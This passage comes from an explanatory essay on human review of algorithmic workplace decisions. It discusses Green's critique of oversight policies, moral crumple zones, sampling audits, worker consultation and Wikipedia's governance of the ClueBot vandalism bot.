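To estimate the error rate, the first platform would also have to review the deactivations of people who did not appeal. There are 90 wrongful deactivations among those 880, so a random sample of 100 would contain about ten. Extrapolating gives about 88 in the whole group, and adding the 60 successful appeals makes 148, close to the true 150. A real sample would give a less exact answer, and the reviewers would need to contact people who might have stopped reading the platform's messages.

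### Whether people find a mixed decision fairer

People who think a process is fair may be more willing to accept a decision, and some companies present human involvement as reassurance. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge decisions made by software alone and by software with a person. The study concerned holiday rentals, not employment. They first interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday homes, then showed 223 online participants a scenario in which a city tried to detect illegal holiday rentals.

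Participants considered the mixed arrangement more capable and more benevolent than full automation. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw it as having more integrity. Participants who perceived more ability and integrity tended to see the process as fairer. It made no clear difference whether the software followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, or whether it used public or non-public data.

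Earlier evidence is inconsistent on whether involving a person makes automated decisions seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues cite two studies, one of them partly their own, that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and a process with a human supervisor. In both, the supervisor only checked the software's decisions, either all of them or those where its confidence was low. A third study found that people could see a mixed process as fairer when the person evaluated the software's advice before deciding, but this depended on the task's complexity and whether participants saw the alternatives side by side.

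These studies measure opinions about a process, so they cannot show whether a reviewer corrects mistakes. Participants in the holiday-rental study read a description of the decision-maker that would fit a reviewer who reverses a third of decisions as well as one who reverses none. A worker who has just lost an account may also judge the process differently. In Corgnet's laboratory experiment, described earlier, workers tended to react more negatively when a human dismissed them than when an algorithm did.

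## The argument for checking the system instead of each decision

A successful appeal corrects one decision but leaves the software unchanged. If a panel cancels Marta's warning because she was clearing up a spill, the scanner will still count the time she spends clearing up the next one as idle. Some researchers therefore want regulators to focus less on who reviews each decision and more on whether an employer should use the software at all, how often it is wrong and who can have it changed.

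An influential version of this argument concerns governments, not employers. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that:

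- people cannot reliably do the checking that these policies assign to them
- requiring it anyway makes flawed systems seem safe enough to use
- it shifts blame from the people who built and bought a system to the people who operate it

### Whether people can do the checking

According to Green, policies that call for meaningful oversight expect reviewers to have the authority to override the software, to understand it and to consider all the relevant information. American judges could already override risk scores for defendants, and often did so to detain people whom the software would have released. In experiments, explanations sometimes increased people's trust in recommendations, even wrong ones. People still showed automation bias after training. In simulated cases, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to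 consider.

Green sees a contradiction in how agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

None of this depends on who employs the reviewer, so it should apply to a recruiter who checks a hiring score. It applies less well to discipline, because whether Marta was clearing up a spill is a question about what happened, not a prediction. An HR officer who asks Marta's supervisor will have better evidence than the software has.

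The evidence is also more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Jobindex's recruiters removed most of their AI's gender imbalance, although the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study seem to have made hiring worse by overruling a test. There is also a counterexample in government, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* reports that the staff's decisions had smaller racial disparities than the software's recommendations. Most of the workers interviewed thought the software was biased, and they had noticed from daily use that it often scored people with long public agency records too high. Smaller disparities do not prove that the decisions were more accurate, but these workers had learned a specific weakness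 of their software and adjusted for it.

### Whether a reviewer makes bad software acceptable

Regulators such as the ICO treat a reviewer's constant agreement with software as a warning sign, which implies that good reviewers should sometimes override it. But Green argues that an agency whose software needs frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But judges have no reason to consult a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court's doubts about the score's accuracy remain unresolved. An employer takes a similar position if it promotes its software as more objective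 than supervisors but responds to complaints by saying that supervisors always have the final word.

This argument applies only partly to private employers. A public agency may need political approval for a controversial tool, and promising human oversight can help it win that approval. A company can usually buy software without such approval, so abolishing the review requirement would not stop the purchase. In Britain, employers are now allowed to automate most personnel decisions anyway.

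Where the law makes review a condition, however, it has much the effect Green describes. Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a court accepts that a person was really involved, and SB 947 lets a Californian employer act on a recommendation that someone has corroborated. Employers have their own reasons to drop software that picks bad recruits, but less reason to drop software that wrongly dismisses people who are cheap to replace.

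### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over it, while the system's reputation survives. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and notes that organisations can create such a role by accident or on purpose.

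Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief's department had chosen to give them a system that, by his own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

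In employment, the law leaves more of the responsibility with the company, because a dismissed worker generally sues the company and not the HR officer. The company can still blame its managers. Amazon told Reuters that some managers had wrongly used discipline instead of coaching, which may have been right, but those managers were working with the company's own measurements and rules. A company can also blame its vendor. Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, propose making vendors jointly liable when their products infringe workers' rights, which would let a worker pursue both companies even if each blamed the other.

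One proposal for making oversight meaningful is to increase reviewers' liability so that they pay more attention. That could work if reviewers have the time and information to find mistakes. Otherwise, it would only worsen the crumple zone problem by blaming them more for errors they couldn't catch. Green suggests that an operator's blame should depend on whether the organisation should have used the tool at all and whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to catch its errors. By that standard, Marta's HR officer deserves some blame for not asking about the empty box, but the people who designed a process that required only a thirty-second click deserve more.

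### What only an individual review can do

Rules cannot anticipate every situation. *Better Together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), an article on the AI Act, gives the example of an employee who misses deadlines after a personal loss. A manager might offer more time, whereas software would flag poor performance. An audit could confirm that the software treats all groups equally without helping this employee.

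Green agrees that some decisions need this kind of judgment, but would keep software out of many of them. The case for leaving a decision to people is stronger when it needs more discretion and when the software is less trustworthy. By this standard, software might reasonably check whether a driver's licence has expired, but should have little part in deciding how long to wait for a grieving employee to recover.

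Review also gives the worker someone who has to answer to them. Corrêa and colleagues point out that software cannot compensate a victim or be deterred by a penalty, so people or companies have to be liable for it. A company can be liable without anyone having reviewed the individual case, but a reviewer is a person whom the worker can question and who has to give reasons. Stephen Normandin, who got a series of emails, never had such a person. A reviewer who cannot change anything is only there for the worker to get angry at. Corrêa and colleagues call the individual overseer "the last and weakest link" and worry that the AI Act puts a disproportionate burden on that person.

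Perhaps the most persuasive reply to Green is that bad results may come from badly designed review. If Joseph Gomez's checklist at Amazon had included the clock entries, he might have caught any mistake in Daequan Smith's record without having to overcome a psychological bias. Green accepts that better design could help, and thinks it is promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation.

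But better review would not have slowed the pace Gerald Bryson had to keep up. Green makes a similar point about surveillance tools that are unjust even when they work as intended. Better review could make such a tool harder to criticise, because its defenders could truthfully say it rarely makes mistakes.

### A narrower ban

Adams-Prassl reaches a related conclusion on legal grounds. Article 22 applies one rule to loans, health care, public services and jobs, and regulators and courts in different countries have disagreed even about when a decision is "solely" automated. Adding a person can also make decisions worse. The 2025 discussion note cites what Crootof, Kaminski and Price call the "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at"), the mistake of assuming that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both.

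Adams-Prassl and colleagues' 2023 blueprint bans only automated termination, partly because of the harm that dismissal does. They also argue that this ban is practical, because employers already have to identify the moment of dismissal to work out notice and pay, so a court can ask who made the decision.

For other decisions, workers could ask for a human review and challenge the method as well as the data. Suppose a performance score leads to a formal warning. If the data were wrong, the employer would have to correct them and recalculate the score. If the score did not measure performance, the employer would have to correct the warning even though the data were accurate. The GDPR's right to correct personal data does not clearly cover either remedy.

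The blueprint requires "meaningful" human involvement in every termination without first requiring evidence that such involvement catches errors. Green would assume that oversight does not work until someone shows that it does. The blueprint's justification is instead that managers should remain responsible for ending someone's job. That principle is reasonable, but following it doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful dismissals.

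### Testing before anyone loses a job

Green would require an agency to publish a written case for using an algorithm, including evidence that staff can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would oversee the algorithm.

A warehouse could run the second kind of test on 100 old warnings that an independent team has investigated, finding 40 of them wrongful. Suppose officers who see the software's recommendation catch 12 of the 40, while officers who see only the underlying records catch 20, and both groups cancel equally few correct warnings. The employer would then know, before using the software on anyone, that showing officers the recommendation makes their review worse.

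The employer or vendor should pay for the test, but neither should choose the cases. Atkinson and Collins propose a regulator that licenses algorithmic management systems, and that regulator could supervise the testing. Even a good test would miss problems that develop later, such as tired reviewers in the peak season or a new warehouse layout that lengthens the gaps between scans.

Private companies have no equivalent of the city council that might approve a police department's software. A licensing regulator and worker representatives could each fill part of that role.

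### Audits, samples and published rates

Under the blueprint, employers would assess every year how their systems affect pay, hours, safety, promotion and access to work. They would consult worker representatives, give them and regulators the full results, and publish a version without confidential details. The Platform Work Directive requires a narrower evaluation at least every two years. The blueprint's annual assessment could catch racial disparities like those in the pymetrics data, or a rise in injuries after a target went up.

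Audits of outcomes can miss errors that affect everyone equally. If software wrongly flags 2% of workers in every group, a comparison between groups will show no difference. The employer also assesses itself, so the audit's reliability depends on how well outsiders can check it.

Somebody has to investigate individual cases to find wrongful decisions. An independent auditor could take a random sample of 200 from the 13,000 notices that a warehouse like JFK8 issues in a year. Investigating each one for an hour would take 200 hours, whereas reviewing all 13,000 for 20 minutes each would take more than 4,300. If 20 of the 200 are wrongful, the true rate among all 13,000 is probably between 6% and 15%.

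The sample directly helps only those 20 people. But if 15 of them had a faulty scanner, the employer can search for every notice that coincided with a scanner fault and correct perhaps 1,000. If the 20 errors have 20 different causes, the employer can find the rest only by reviewing each notice. Reviewing notices again will also miss errors that left no trace, such as a spill that nobody recorded and the worker has forgotten.

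Employers could also publish how often reviewers override recommendations and how often appeals succeed, using definitions set by a regulator. These figures are easy to collect and would reveal a site where reviewers approved all 5,000 recommendations, or one that issued three times as many warnings as another under the same rules. Green suggests checking overrides for racial disparities, which could reveal managers who mostly cancel warnings for one group. But the rates cannot show whether the overrides were right, and reviewers who know the rates are being watched may cancel a few weak cases to make them look respectable. It would be safer to publish the rates only alongside the error rate from an independent sample.

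### Time for reviewers, a say for workers and outright bans

Reviewers need protection if they are to find mistakes. A 2022 California bill, which the blueprint cites, would have required employers to give reviewers enough authority, discretion, resources and time. Employers could set a minimum time per case and keep override rates out of reviewers' own appraisals, and labour inspectors could check the logs. Reviewers would then catch mistakes they overlook when hurried. They would still lack facts missing from the file unless they used the time to ask for them, and an unreasonable target would stay in place.

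Workers often know about such problems before anyone else. The pickers in Marta's warehouse could have told her employer that the scanner records time spent clearing up a spill as idleness. The blueprint would require employers to consult worker representatives when they buy, configure or change a system. An employer that uses Microsoft Teams, for example, can consult its own staff before switching on the monitoring features, which Microsoft cannot do for every workplace that uses the software.

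Consultation works badly if representatives cannot understand the system or see its results. Atkinson and Collins cite a survey by Britain's Trades Union Congress in which only 21% of workers were confident that they or their union could effectively challenge an algorithmic decision. They propose specially trained "technology representatives". The blueprint would give representatives access to workers' data, with those workers' consent. It would also let representatives sue on behalf of a group, so that an employer could not settle with one person and leave the fault in place. Job applicants would still have no representative, because they are not yet part of the workforce.

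Legislators could ban some uses. The blueprint's list includes monitoring in bathrooms, monitoring conversations with worker representatives, and predicting whether workers will exercise their legal rights. Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, used software to give hundreds of its stores a "risk score" for union activity. If a company closed a store because of such a score, there would be no decision about an individual worker to review, and the GDPR might not apply because the data could be anonymous. A ban would cover that case, provided someone could discover why the store had closed. Bans do nothing about badly run systems that remain legal, and legislators can only ban harmful uses they have thought of.

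### What happened when Wikipedia's editors objected to a bot

On Wikipedia, people changed a system that judged their work. University of Colorado's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study that Jason Thatcher and four colleagues published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. They examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, software that automatically removed edits it identified as vandalism. It caught about 70% of vandalism at the time but also removed some legitimate contributors' edits.

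The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. Contributors could not alter the bot, but they could complain to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could raise the problem with the developers. In response to objections, the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and error rates later fell.

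The study follows one bot and doesn't compare it with a similar bot that faced no committee, so the developers might have reduced the errors anyway. It does show in detail how a complaint can lead to a change in the software. In a warehouse, a committee with that power could respond to Marta's complaint by adding a scanner code for tasks that a supervisor assigns. The code would protect everyone who later cleared up a spill, including people who would never dare to appeal.

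*Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, by Dalgali and Crowston, explains that a bot's operator needs permission from the Bot Approvals Group, made up of bot developers, users and editors, before the bot may edit. The group's power to refuse approval may be the most useful part to copy. Most employers decide alone whether to use an automated system, although in some European countries worker representatives have co-determination rights that go further than consultation.

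Other features of Wikipedia are harder to reproduce. Its contributors are volunteers, so they lose no wages if a bot wrongly removes an edit, and another person can restore it. They can also criticise a bot in public without worrying that its owner will dismiss them. The debates about ClueBot were open to everyone, whereas an employer cannot publish workers' disciplinary files. According to *Open algorithmic systems*, Wikipedia is unusual even among online platforms, most of which develop such software in-house and give the public little chance to influence it.

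Even on Wikipedia, some people can object more easily than others. *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017), an ethnographic study, found that people need expertise to take part in such a heavily automated community, and that they learn it on the site. A newcomer whose first edit disappears may leave without discovering that the committee exists. Agency temps and rejected applicants would probably have the same difficulty with a workplace committee.

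Wikipedia's editors and bot developers also broadly shared the goal of an encyclopedia without vandalism, so they mainly had to agree on which edits the bot had misjudged. Marta's employer might readily accept a scanner code for spills, because counting them as idleness helps nobody. It would have much more reason to resist if the committee wanted to raise the 30-minute threshold or slow the pace of work, and a committee that could only advise could not make it agree.
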